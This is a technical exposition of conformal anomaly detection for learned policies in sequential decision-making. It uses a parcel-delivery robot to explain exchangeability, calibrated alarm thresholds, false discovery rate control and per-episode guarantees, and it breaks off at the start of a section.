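# Conformal anomaly detection for sequential decision-making, and the coverage guarantees that hold for learned policies

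## Learned policies, anomaly scores and exchangeability

Conformal anomaly detection is a statistical method for deciding when an observation is unusual enough to raise an alarm. It scores each case using any numerical measure of strangeness, compares a new case's score with those of known normal cases (the calibration set), and raises the alarm when the new score ranks near the top. The user picks an error rate, say 5 per cent, and the method is guaranteed to flag normal cases no more often than that, whatever the distribution of the data. This guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that the order of the cases carries no information.

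In sequential decision-making, a system acts, observes the result and acts again. Each observation depends on the previous one and on the action taken in between, so order matters. Whether the coverage guarantee holds depends on which cases are compared and on what has changed since the calibration set was collected.

The method came out of work on prediction by Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and colleagues in the late 1990s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) dates the earliest versions to 1998 and 1999, and the simpler version that sets aside data for calibration to 2002.

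### A delivery robot and its policy

For example, a robot might carry parcels from a mail room to offices in the same building. Its *state* at each moment consists of its position, speed, battery charge, and distances to the walls and people around it. It then takes an *action*, which is a setting for the wheel motors. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot observes into an action. Here it is a neural network trained in a simulated copy of the building. An *episode*, which many papers call a rollout or a trajectory, is one complete delivery, from the mail room to the handover or to the point where the robot gives up.

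What follows an action is partly a matter of chance, since a wheel may slip or somebody may step out of a lift. *Transition probabilities* describe this: $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. Write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy picks action $a$ in state $s$, and $p(s_0)$ for the probability of starting in state $s_0$. An episode $\tau$ of $H$ steps then has probability

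$$P(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The building determines the transitions $T$, and the network determines the policy $\pi$. A robot's policy helps generate its own future inputs, whereas a program that labels photographs doesn't affect which photographs it receives, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for anomaly detectors.

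### Anomaly scores

An *anomaly score*, or nonconformity score in the conformal literature, is a number that increases with how strange a step or episode looks. Three kinds are common in work on learned policies.

Prediction error needs a second network, a dynamics model, trained on normal episodes to predict the next state from the current state and action. The score is the gap between prediction and outcome, for instance $\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat{s}_{t+1} \rVert^2$. If a cleaner has just waxed the floor, the wheels spin, the robot stops short of the predicted spot, and the score jumps. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, named the principle "anomaly detection by prediction failure". However, a large error may come either from an abnormal floor or from a moment that nobody could have predicted well, like the person stepping out of the lift. *Adaptive World-Models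 for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)* (2026) therefore divides each error by the model's own estimate of its uncertainty in that prediction. Another remedy, which Mittag and colleagues include in their benchmark, draws many candidate next states from several models and keeps only the smallest error, so the score stays low if the outcome was close to any candidate.

Another kind of score measures how far the current observation lies from the training data, without considering what happens next. The classical choice is the squared Mahalanobis distance, $(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$, where $x$ is the new observation and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance matrix of normal observations. It measures each direction in units of its normal spread, so half a metre sideways in a narrow corridor counts for more than half a metre along it. Camera images need a more flexible score. In *Failure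 Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) train a network on observations from successful episodes to reproduce the outputs of a second network, whose weights are random and frozen. The score is the mismatch between the two networks' outputs, which is small for familiar observations and large for unfamiliar ones.

For policies that draw their actions from a learned probability distribution, the anomaly score can measure how much many actions sampled at the same observation disagree. Variance is a bad measure of this, because a good policy will sample both ways round a pillar in the corridor, which raises the variance even though both are safe. Römer and colleagues therefore estimate entropy, which is low when the samples cluster tightly around a few options and high when they spread everywhere. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking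 Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, compare plans over time instead. Their policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few and plan again, so successive plans overlap. The score adds up the statistical distances between the overlapping parts, and it grows quickly when the plan keeps switching between the left and right of the pillar.

### What the alarm is meant to catch

People build such alarms for at least three purposes, and an alarm built for one may not serve another. The first is to catch an *unfamiliar state*, which training hardly covered. The second is to catch a *changed environment*, in which the transition probabilities differ from those in training. The third is to catch a *coming failure*, such as the parcel not arriving. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish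 the first two and note that detectors built for changed transitions overlook unfamiliar states.

Suppose an office party leaves balloons all over the corridor. The robot's camera has never recorded anything like it, but the floor and wheels behave as before, and the robot steers round the balloons and delivers the parcel. The state is unfamiliar, but nothing else is wrong. A good dynamics model might not detect this, since, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) observe in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can enter unfamiliar territory where every transition remains perfectly predictable.

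Now suppose the camera feed starts to lag by half a second. Every picture looks ordinary, and in a quiet building the robot may still complete its rounds, but the link between an action and the picture that follows it has changed. Faults of this type are hard to detect. On two simulated tasks with delayed observations, the detector that performed best overall in tests by Mittag and colleagues scored a delayed step higher than a normal one only about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

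Finally, the robot may carry a parcel smoothly to the wrong office along a familiar corridor. Neither the state nor the environment is new, and because the policy acts consistently, disagreement among its actions also stays low. Agia and colleagues treat such failures as a separate class and use a separate monitor for them, a vision-language model that assesses from video whether the task is progressing.

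Measurements also show the gap between novelty and failure. Römer and colleagues sorted robot episodes by outcome and by whether they had altered the conditions, so they could examine successes under altered conditions and failures under familiar ones. A score based on distance to clusters of familiar observations let only 24 per cent of successful episodes pass without an alarm. This makes the score nearly useless as a failure alarm, though many of the alarms may have correctly detected novelty. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses one stage to find anomalies and another to pick out those that compromise the task. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues had argued in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022) for a similar shift, from focusing on unfamiliar inputs themselves to focusing on how competently the whole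 robot handles them.

### Error rates and distances

A *false alarm* is an alarm on a normal case, and a *miss* is an anomalous or failing case that raises no alarm. What counts as an error depends on the detector's purpose. For example, an alarm at the balloons is a success for a novelty detector but a false alarm for a failure detector. In prediction, *coverage* is the probability that the method's set of answers contains the true outcome. For an alarm, it is the probability that a normal case passes, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. The *nominal* rate is the one the user asked for, and the *realised* rate is the one that occurs.

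It also matters whether false alarms are counted per step or per episode. Mittag and colleagues set their thresholds so that about 5 per cent of normal steps would exceed them, and the actual rate was between 4.7 and 5.1 per cent for fourteen of their fifteen detectors. But their episodes run for up to 500 or 1,000 steps, so a full-length episode with no fault would contain about 25 to 50 flagged steps. If an operator stopped the robot at each one, it would never complete a delivery. Many papers therefore bound the probability of *any* false alarm during an episode.

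The standard guarantee bounds false alarms but not missed anomalies. Even a random score unrelated to the robot satisfies a 5 per cent bound, because it flags 5 per cent of normal cases, but it also misses 95 per cent of anomalous ones. Conformal calibration limits false alarms whatever the score, but it does not make the score better at detecting anomalies, which is why Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in applying the method. Römer and colleagues note that bounding misses would require assuming access to data on failures, and for most robots nobody has a representative collection of those.

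One more quantity measures how far two situations differ. The *total variation distance* between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) = \sup_A \lvert P(A) - Q(A) \rvert.$$

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. If 10 per cent of deliveries took longer than five minutes before the waxing and 25 per cent do afterwards, the distance between the two distributions of episodes is at least 0.15, and the gap may be larger for some other event. The alarm going off is also an event, so with the score and threshold fixed, its probability can change by no more than the total variation distance.

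### Exchangeability within and between episodes

Random quantities $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are *exchangeable* if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, meaning that $(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ and $(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)})$ have the same distribution for every permutation $\sigma$. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this condition, but independence isn't required. For example, if an auditor draws fifty delivery logs at random from a drawer of two hundred without replacement, the draws are dependent because each one changes which logs remain, but every order of the fifty is equally likely.

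Suppose there are 99 calibration scores and one new score. If all 100 are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100. An alarm that sounds when the new score is among the five highest therefore has a 5 per cent chance of being false. The conformal p-value is the new score's rank, counted from the highest, divided by 100. This result holds whatever the scores measure.

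Steps within an episode do not behave like this. Say the robot records its distance from the destination every ten seconds:

- as it happened: 40, 34, 27, 21, 15, 8, 0 metres
- shuffled: 15, 40, 0, 27, 8, 34, 21 metres

Exchangeability would require the real log and the shuffled one to be equally probable. The shuffled one is practically impossible, because in it the robot covers 40 metres in ten seconds and then drives away from the door it has just reached.

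Anomaly scores have the same problem. Prediction errors tend to rise late in an episode, for our robot perhaps because doorways are harder to predict than corridors, and a threshold set on corridor steps will then flag ordinary doorways. Mittag and colleagues checked for this by taking fault-free episodes and labelling the later steps as if a fault had begun. Eight of their fifteen detectors still distinguished the later steps from the earlier ones. In their earlier benchmark, one detector ranked faulty steps above normal ones 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 54 per cent when the normal steps came from the same point in a fault-free twin episode, so the detector had mostly been responding to how late a step came in the episode.

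Over seven separate deliveries, the highest scores the robot reached were 2.1, 1.7, 3.0, 1.9, 2.4, 1.8 and 2.2. If every delivery starts afresh from the mail room, with the same policy and in the same building, nobody could tell a shuffled list of these scores from the original, so the scores are exchangeable. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) likewise reduce each trajectory to a single summary score. Exchangeability then has to hold only between trajectories, and the steps within a trajectory may depend on each other in any way.

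Separate episodes can therefore be exchangeable, but only with some care. If the robot starts each delivery where the last one ended, or with the battery charge left over from it, each episode depends on the one before. If the robot keeps learning between deliveries, later episodes come from a different policy. The guarantee also depends on which episodes count as normal. Agia and colleagues calibrate only on successful episodes, so their bound covers new successful episodes from the same distribution.

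### Three ways the assumption fails

The formula for $P(\tau)$ shows all three ways. *Dependence between steps* arises because each step's factors are conditional on the state that the previous step produced, and it would remain even if the robot and the building never changed. A *changed environment* replaces $T$ or the distribution of starting states $p(s_0)$, and a *changed policy* replaces $\pi$.

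The alarm is often meant to detect a changed environment. When the environment changes, the new episodes no longer match the calibration set, their scores rise, and the alarm goes off, as intended, because exchangeability has failed. Changes that users don't want flagged are a problem. Ward and colleagues list hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in how operators behave, any of which can shift the scores until the threshold no longer gives the error rate it was set for.

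A change of policy may be harmless or even intended. Suppose the makers retrain the network and the robot now prefers the east corridor, which is shorter. The building is the same and the parcels arrive sooner, but the calibration set contains hardly any east-corridor episodes, so a distance score may flag every delivery. We cannot tell from the rank of a score whether $T$ or $\pi$ has changed. A prediction-error score seems better suited to separating them, because it measures only how well the dynamics model predicts the next state from a given state and action, whichever policy chose the action, but engineers fitted that model to episodes of the old policy, so it is likely to be least accurate in the corridor that policy avoided.

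## Proofs for exchangeable data: from an anomaly score to a calibrated alarm

We assume for now that nothing changes between the robot's deliveries and that each delivery gets a single score, such as its largest prediction error. The scores are then exchangeable, so we can use them to build an alarm and give a short proof that its false-alarm rate is bounded.

### Split conformal calibration

The usual procedure divides the available normal deliveries into two groups, hence the name *split* conformal calibration. It has four steps:

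1. Train the score on the first group, for instance by fitting the dynamics model, and then freeze it.
2. Apply the frozen score to the $n$ deliveries in the second group, the calibration set. Call the results $S_1, \dots, S_n$.
3. Score the new delivery in the same way, call the result $S_{n+1}$, and compute the conformal p-value
$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : S_i \ge S_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$
4. Raise the alarm if $p \le \alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the nominal false-alarm rate.

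The split matters because a dynamics model fits the deliveries it was trained on better than new ones. If engineers calibrated on the same deliveries, the calibration scores would be too low, and ordinary new deliveries would look anomalous by comparison. For the same reason, the scoring function must stay fixed after training and not adapt to the calibration set or the new cases. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, warn that several well-known detectors, including COPOD and ECOD, break this rule.

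*Full* conformal prediction avoids the split by training on all the data with the new case included. This treats every case the same way but requires a new training run for each new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues note that practitioners mostly prefer the split version because it trains the model only once.

### The rank argument

The proof uses only counting and exchangeability. Let $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$. The numerator of $p$ counts how many of the $n+1$ scores, including the new score itself, are at least as large as the new score. The alarm goes off exactly when this count is at most $k$.

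A score is *extreme* if at most $k$ of the $n+1$ scores, itself included, are at least as large as it is. Any list of $n+1$ numbers contains at most $k$ extreme scores, because every extreme score is at least as large as the smallest extreme score, and by definition at most $k$ scores are that large.

Now use exchangeability. Since reordering the cases leaves their joint distribution unchanged, each of the $n+1$ positions has the same probability $q$ of holding an extreme score. The expected number of extreme scores is therefore $(n+1)q$, and it cannot exceed $k$. The new delivery sets off the alarm exactly when its own score is extreme, so

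$$P(p \le \alpha) = q \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

Without ties, exactly $k$ scores are extreme and the false-alarm rate equals $k/(n+1)$. Ties can only lower it.

The proof uses only the order of the scores, so it holds for any score and any distribution. Angelopoulos and colleagues derive the same result from the permutation test, which Pitman formalised in 1937. The test compares the data in their actual order with every possible reordering, and here the comparison depends only on the rank of the last score.

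The guarantee fails without the two ones in the formula. With five calibration deliveries, a normal delivery has a one-in-six chance of scoring higher than all five. Without the ones, its p-value would then be 0, so an alarm set to 5 per cent, or even to 0.1 per cent, would go off on 17 per cent of normal deliveries.

### An alarm from nineteen deliveries

If $n = 19$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, then $k = 1$ and the threshold is the largest of the nineteen calibration scores. The alarm goes off only if the new score exceeds this threshold, in which case $p = 1/20$. If the threshold is 3.4, a new delivery scoring 3.5 sets off the alarm and one scoring 3.3 does not.

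With eighteen calibration deliveries, the smallest possible p-value is $1/19$, or about 0.053, so no delivery can raise an alarm at the 0.05 level, however anomalous it is. A false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ requires at least $1/\alpha - 1$ calibration cases, which means 99 for a rate of 1 per cent and 999 for 0.1 per cent.

Adding a few deliveries to the nineteen doesn't help much either. As the number of deliveries grows from 19 to 38, the threshold stays at the largest score and the false-alarm rate falls from 5 to 2.6 per cent, which is stricter than the operator wanted. At 39 deliveries, the second-largest score becomes the threshold and the rate returns to 5 per cent.

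Randomisation removes these jumps. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, study the p-value

$$Q = \frac{A + (E+1)\,U}{n+1},$$

where $A$ is the number of calibration scores above the new one, $E$ is the number equal to it, and $U$ is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For a normal case $Q$ is exactly uniform, whatever $n$ is. With nine calibration deliveries, a new score above all nine gives a $Q$ somewhere between 0 and 0.1, and an alarm at 5 per cent goes off half the time. The false-alarm rate is then exactly 5 per cent. But even a delivery that is obviously wrong sets off the alarm only half the time, and few operators would accept a safety alarm that depends on a coin toss.

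Randomisation also doesn't supply the information that a small calibration set lacks. In a simulation by Deng and Fu with 50 calibration scores, tests at the 5 per cent level flagged 37 per cent of anomalies with the ordinary p-value and 42 per cent with the randomised one. A test based on the true distribution of normal scores flagged 44 per cent. Randomisation closed most of the gap here because 5 per cent falls between two possible p-values when $n = 50$. Repeating the random draw doesn't reduce the remaining error, which comes from estimating the tail of the distribution with 50 scores.

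### The threshold actually drawn

The guarantee is *marginal*, meaning that the 5 per cent is an average over both the new delivery and the calibration set. If a thousand offices buy the same robot and each calibrates its own alarm on nineteen deliveries, 5 per cent of normal deliveries across all the offices will set off an alarm. But each office keeps the one threshold it calibrated, so if its nineteen deliveries happened to be unusually smooth, its threshold will stay too low.

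For independent scores with a continuous distribution, we can work out exactly how much the rate varies. Replace each calibration score by the probability that a normal delivery scores at least as high. These probabilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The false-alarm rate of the threshold is the smallest of the nineteen, because the threshold is the largest score. It exceeds $x$ only if all nineteen do, so

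$$P(\text{rate} > x) = (1-x)^{19}.$$

This is the Beta(1, 19) distribution. Its mean is 0.05, as guaranteed, but the probability that the rate exceeds 10 per cent is $0.9^{19}$, or about 0.135. More than one office in eight therefore gets at least twice the false alarms it asked for. More than half get fewer than they asked for, but their thresholds are higher and so catch fewer anomalies.

For other sizes the threshold is the $k$-th largest calibration score, and its false-alarm rate follows a Beta($k$, $n+1-k$) distribution. Vladimir Vovk worked out this kind of result in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012). For a nominal rate of 5 per cent it gives:

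| Calibration deliveries | Threshold | Standard deviation of the rate | Chance that the rate exceeds 10% | Rate that one office in ten exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest score | 4.8 points | 13.5% | 11.4% |
| 99 | 5th largest | 2.2 points | 2.5% | 7.9% |
| 999 | 50th largest | 0.7 points | under one in a million | 5.9% |

With 999 deliveries, nearly half the offices still exceed 5 per cent, but rarely by much.

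Smaller nominal rates need more calibration data, because the precision of the true false-alarm rate depends roughly on how many calibration scores lie above the threshold. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, note that the spread of the true rate relative to its target $\alpha$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. Even with 1,600 calibration cases, an alarm set to 1 per cent may have a true rate above 1.5 per cent.

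An office that wants a guarantee for its own threshold can ask for a *calibration-conditional* one, for example that with 90 per cent confidence the threshold it has drawn produces false alarms on at most 5 per cent of normal deliveries. By the same formula, an office that uses the largest score as its threshold needs $0.95^n \le 0.1$, which means at least 45 deliveries instead of 19. With 999 deliveries, it should raise the threshold from the 50th largest score to the 41st. This stronger guarantee requires independent scores because it relies on the Beta distribution, while the rank argument requires only exchangeable ones.

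### What share of the alarms is real

Even an exact 5 per cent false-alarm rate says little about whether to believe an alarm. Suppose 1 per cent of deliveries are anomalous and the alarm detects 80 per cent of these. Out of 10,000 deliveries, 100 are anomalous and 80 of them set off the alarm. Of the 9,900 normal deliveries, 5 per cent do so as well, which makes 495. The operator gets 575 alarms, and

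$$\frac{80}{80 + 495} \approx 0.14,$$

so only about 14 per cent of the alarms are real. The guarantee has held throughout, since it concerns the share of normal deliveries that set off the alarm. The operator who has to walk down the corridor each time cares about the share of alarms that were worth the walk.

For half the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8 per cent, which requires at least 123 calibration deliveries. For 80 per cent to be real, it would have to fall to 0.2 per cent, which requires about 500. These figures are optimistic, because a stricter threshold will normally detect fewer anomalies. The operator can't do this calculation in advance without knowing how common anomalies are.

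### Controlling the false discovery rate

An operator who reviews deliveries in batches, say at the end of each week, can avoid this problem. The *false discovery proportion* is the share of flagged cases that are normal, or zero if the alarm flags nothing. The *false discovery rate* is the average of this proportion. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe it in practical terms as wasted investigation effort divided by total investigation effort.

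The standard way to control the false discovery rate is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995. It sorts the batch's $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $r$ for which the $r$-th smallest p-value is at most $\alpha r/m$, and flags the $r$ cases with the smallest p-values.

For example, suppose there are ten deliveries, 99 calibration scores and $\alpha = 0.1$. The four smallest p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.09, and the other six are above 0.1. The limits for the first four are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The third p-value equals its limit and every later one exceeds its limit, so the procedure flags three deliveries. A fixed cut-off at 0.1 would also have flagged the fourth. The cut-off becomes more lenient when a batch contains more small p-values, because a few false alarms do less damage among many real ones.

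The original proof assumed independent p-values, but conformal p-values from one calibration set aren't independent. If the calibration deliveries happened to be unusually smooth, every new delivery gets too small a p-value. Bates and colleagues calculated that the correlation between the p-values of any two normal cases is $1/(n+2)$, which is tiny for a single pair, but a batch contains many pairs.

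Some methods no longer control their false-alarm rate as a result. Fisher's combination test sums the logarithms of the p-values to check whether a batch contains any anomalies. Bates and colleagues proved that for large batches three times the size of the calibration set, the test's false-alarm rate approaches 20.5 per cent instead of the nominal 5. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, it approaches 72 per cent or more.

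The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure survives because the dependence always runs in the same direction. Bates and colleagues proved that the p-values have *positive regression dependence* on the normal cases: if one normal case has a larger p-value, the others become more likely to have large ones too. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a short proof, for independent cases without ties:

1. Pick one normal case from the batch, call it case 1, and add its score to the calibration scores to form a pool of $n+1$. For every other case $i$, let $C_i$ be the number of scores in the pool that are at least as large as its own.
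2. The p-value $p_1$ depends only on where case 1 ranks within the pool. The counts $C_i$ depend only on which scores are in the pool, not on which of them belongs to case 1. By exchangeability, $p_1$ is therefore independent of all the counts.
3. The p-value of case $i$ is $(1 + C_i)/(n+1)$ if its score is above that of case 1, and $C_i/(n+1)$ otherwise. Hold the counts fixed and raise $p_1$, which means moving case 1 down the ranking. Some of the other cases now rank above it, and their p-values go up. None can go down.

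Why this is enough takes a little algebra. Let $R$ be the number of cases the procedure flags, and write $t_r = \alpha r/m$. A flagged normal case $i$ adds $1/R$ to the false discovery proportion, so on average it contributes

$$\sum_{r=1}^{m} \frac{1}{r}\,P(p_i \le t_r,\ R = r) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} P(R = r \mid p_i \le t_r).$$

The inequality holds because $P(p_i \le t_r) \le \alpha r/m$, by the rank argument (terms in which this probability is zero drop out). If the condition after the bar were the same in every term, the probabilities on the right would add up to at most 1. The condition does change with $r$, but in a harmless direction. A larger $r$ allows a larger $p_i$, which makes the other p-values tend to be larger too, so that the procedure flags fewer cases. Hence

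$$P(R \le r-1 \mid p_i \le t_r) \;\ge\; P(R \le r-1 \mid p_i \le t_{r-1}).$$

Each $P(R = r \mid p_i \le t_r)$ equals $P(R \le r \mid p_i \le t_r) - P(R \le r-1 \mid p_i \le t_r)$. After applying this inequality, neighbouring terms cancel, so the sum is again at most 1. Each normal case therefore contributes at most $\alpha/m$. With $m_0$ normal cases in the batch, the false discovery rate is at most $\alpha m_0/m \le \alpha$.

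If many cases are anomalous, this bound is well below $\alpha$, and the procedure is stricter than it needs to be. Storey's correction estimates the share of normal cases from the data and relaxes the limits accordingly. The correction can fail when p-values are positively dependent, but Bates and colleagues proved that it remains valid for conformal p-values.

Randomised p-values also keep the guarantee, provided each case gets its own independent draw. Giving the smallest random numbers to the cases with the highest scores, because they look most suspicious, can break the guarantee. Deng and Fu tried this with 19 calibration scores and 1,000 tests, half of them on normal cases. At a nominal 5 per cent, the false discovery rate rose to 31 per cent in one setting and 36 per cent in another, while independent draws kept it near 2.5 per cent.

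### Batches and small calibration sets

When a procedure controls the false discovery rate, whether it flags a delivery depends on which other deliveries are in the batch. In simulations, Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, held one anomalous case and its p-value fixed and changed only the other cases in the batch. When that case was the only anomaly in a batch of 25, the procedure flagged it about 75 per cent of the time. In a batch of 250 this fell to 45 per cent, and replacing nine of the normal cases with anomalies raised it to 70 per cent.

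The size of the calibration set also limits how few cases the procedure can flag. No p-value can be below $1/(n+1)$, so a batch of $m$ needs at least $m/(\alpha(n+1))$ flagged cases before it can flag any. Hennhöfer and Preisach give the example of 1,000 calibration cases, a batch of 1,000 and $\alpha = 0.1$, where the procedure flags at least ten cases or none. A batch with only five anomalies will then usually produce no alarms, however good the score is. (Other limits on detection power come up in a later section.)

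The false discovery rate is an average, so the proportion of false alarms in a single batch can be much higher. In a week without anomalies, for example, every alarm is false, and a 10 per cent bound on the rate means only that the chance of any alarm that week is at most 10 per cent. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) therefore bounds the proportion itself rather than its average.

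### P-values for one calibration set

The average also runs over calibration sets, so an office with an unlucky set can have a false discovery rate above the nominal level. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated many calibration sets of 1,000 cases each, with a nominal rate of 10 per cent. For 31 per cent of the sets, the false discovery rate averaged over many batches exceeded 10 per cent.

Moving a single threshold, as in the example with 45 deliveries, doesn't solve this, because the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure chooses its cut-off after seeing the batch. The correction has to hold for all possible cut-offs at once. Bates and colleagues construct p-values for which it does. Their starting point is that flagging every case with $p \le i/(n+1)$ has a true false-alarm rate equal to the $i$-th smallest of $n$ independent uniform numbers, $U_{(i)}$. Suppose we can find limits $b_1 \le b_2 \le \dots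 \le b_n$ such that

$$P\big(U_{(1)} \le b_1,\ \dots,\ U_{(n)} \le b_n\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

The adjustment then replaces each p-value $i/(n+1)$ with $b_i$ and leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged. For any cut-off $t$ below 1, the adjusted alarm flags a case only if its original rank $i$ satisfies $b_i \le t$. If $i$ is the largest such rank, the true false-alarm rate is $U_{(i)}$. For a share of at least $1 - \delta$ of all calibration sets, $U_{(i)} \le b_i \le t$ at all cut-offs simultaneously. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of separate cases are also independent, so even Fisher's test works again.

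The limits should be tight for small $i$, since only small p-values lead to alarms. The textbook confidence band for a distribution function adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.039 for $n = 1000$ and $\delta = 0.1$, which would bury the smallest ones. Bates and colleagues use a generalised version of an inequality due to Simes instead, for which

$$b_1 = 1 - \delta^{2/n}.$$

With the same $n$ and $\delta$, this raises the smallest p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046 and a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038. A Monte Carlo version uses the Simes limits for the smallest p-values and tighter limits for larger ones. It uses simulated uniform numbers to check that all the limits hold simultaneously with probability $1 - \delta$.

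The Simes adjustment raises p-values substantially when the calibration set is small. With 19 deliveries and $\delta = 0.1$, the smallest adjusted p-value is about 0.23, so an alarm set at 5 per cent can never go off. Reaching 0.05 takes 90 deliveries, compared with 45 for a single threshold chosen in advance and 19 for the marginal guarantee.

Bates and colleagues tested the Monte Carlo version on seven public data sets, using the isolation forest, a common anomaly detector, with Storey's correction and a nominal false discovery rate of 20 per cent. Four of the seven show the range of results:

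| Data set | False discovery rate at the 90th percentile of calibration sets, ordinary p-values | Same, adjusted p-values | Anomalies detected, ordinary | Anomalies detected, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |
| Credit card | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |

The stronger guarantee loses almost no detections where the score separates anomalies well, as on the Shuttle data, but it loses more than three quarters of them on the Digits data. The simulations by Hennhöfer and Preisach show the same dependence on calibration size. With 1,000 calibration cases, ordinary p-values detected 56 per cent of anomalies, and Simes-adjusted ones with $\delta = 0.1$ detected 0.1 per cent. With 5,000 cases, the figures were 61 and 48 per cent. At 1,000 cases, the adjustment did keep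 the share of calibration sets exceeding the nominal rate to at most 2 per cent, but that is easy to achieve with an alarm that almost never goes off. For a robot, each calibration case is a whole delivery, so 5,000 cases would be hard to collect. One threshold fixed in advance, with its simple binomial guarantee, will often be more practical.

### Software

Bates and colleagues published a Python package with their adjusted p-values. Several other Python libraries, including MAPIE, crepes and puncc, implement conformal prediction, but mainly for regression and classification. Hennhöfer and colleagues wrote *nonconform* specifically for anomaly detection. It wraps an existing detector, holds out a calibration set, computes the p-values and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. A single setting switches to the calibration-conditional version. They demonstrated it on the Shuttle data with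 1,000 calibration cases and a nominal false discovery rate of 20 per cent. The alarm found 99 per cent of the anomalies, and 18 per cent of the cases it flagged were normal.

The package can also calibrate an already trained detector, such as the monitor on a robot in service, as long as the calibration deliveries were not used in training. One of its options replaces the ranks with a smooth estimate of the score distribution, so it can produce p-values far below $1/(n+1)$, but Hennhöfer and colleagues state that it is not conformal and has no finite-sample guarantee. The options that reuse the same data for training and calibration get finer p-values from a small data set, but their guarantees are weaker than that of the plain split.

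## Proofs for whole episodes under a fixed policy

The alarm described so far can go off only after a delivery ends. An operator would rather know about a problem while the robot is still in the corridor, so the alarm has to check the score at every step. The obvious way is to set a threshold that 5 per cent of scores from normal steps exceed, and to sound the alarm whenever the current score is above it.

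This fails because false alarms add up over an episode. A normal delivery of 200 steps has an expected 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms, however strongly the steps depend on one another. If the steps were independent, only about one normal delivery in 28,500 would finish without an alarm. High scores usually come in clusters, so more deliveries than that will finish without one, but without knowing how the scores cluster, we can only say that between 5 and 100 per cent of normal deliveries would set off the alarm.

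One fix is to divide the 5 per cent error rate equally among the 200 steps, which allows each step a false-alarm probability of 0.00025. The chance of any false alarm during a delivery is then at most 5 per cent. But if each step's conformal threshold is computed from the scores at the same step of earlier deliveries, this level requires at least 3,999 calibration deliveries.

### The largest score of an episode

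Treating the whole delivery as one case brings the requirement back down to nineteen. Let $s_{i,t}$ be the score of episode $i$ at step $t$. It may depend on everything that has happened in the episode so far. Each calibration episode contributes only its largest score,

$$M_i = \max_t s_{i,t}.$$

Let $c$ be the $k$-th largest of $M_1, \dots, M_n$, with $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$ as before. During a new episode, the alarm goes off at the first step where the score exceeds $c$.

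The proof takes two lines. Some step of the new episode exceeds $c$ exactly when the largest one does, so

$$P(\text{alarm at any step}) = P(M_{n+1} > c) \le \frac{k}{n+1} \le \alpha.$$

The inequality follows from applying the rank argument to $M_1, \dots, M_{n+1}$, which are exchangeable because the episodes are exchangeable and $M$ is the same function of each. Steps within an episode can be dependent, since the proof uses their scores only through the maximum. The alarm can be raised before the episode ends, because once a score exceeds $c$, the maximum does too.

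The same proof covers scores summed over the last few steps, which smooths out isolated spikes. It also covers some combinations of alarms. Römer and colleagues raise an alarm only when a score for observations and a score for actions both exceed their thresholds. If each threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, so does the combination, because it sounds only when the observation alarm does. An alarm that sounds when *either* score is too high could have a false-alarm rate as high as $2\alpha$. To keep that rate at 5 per cent, each score would need a threshold with a 2.5 per cent false-alarm rate, which requires at least 39 calibration episodes.

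The weakness of the maximum is that the hardest moment of a normal episode sets the threshold for all the others. If prediction errors regularly reach 3 in doorways but only 0.6 in the corridor, an error of 2.5 in the corridor will fall below a threshold of 3.4 and not be flagged, even though no error that large has occurred there before.

### A threshold that follows the episode

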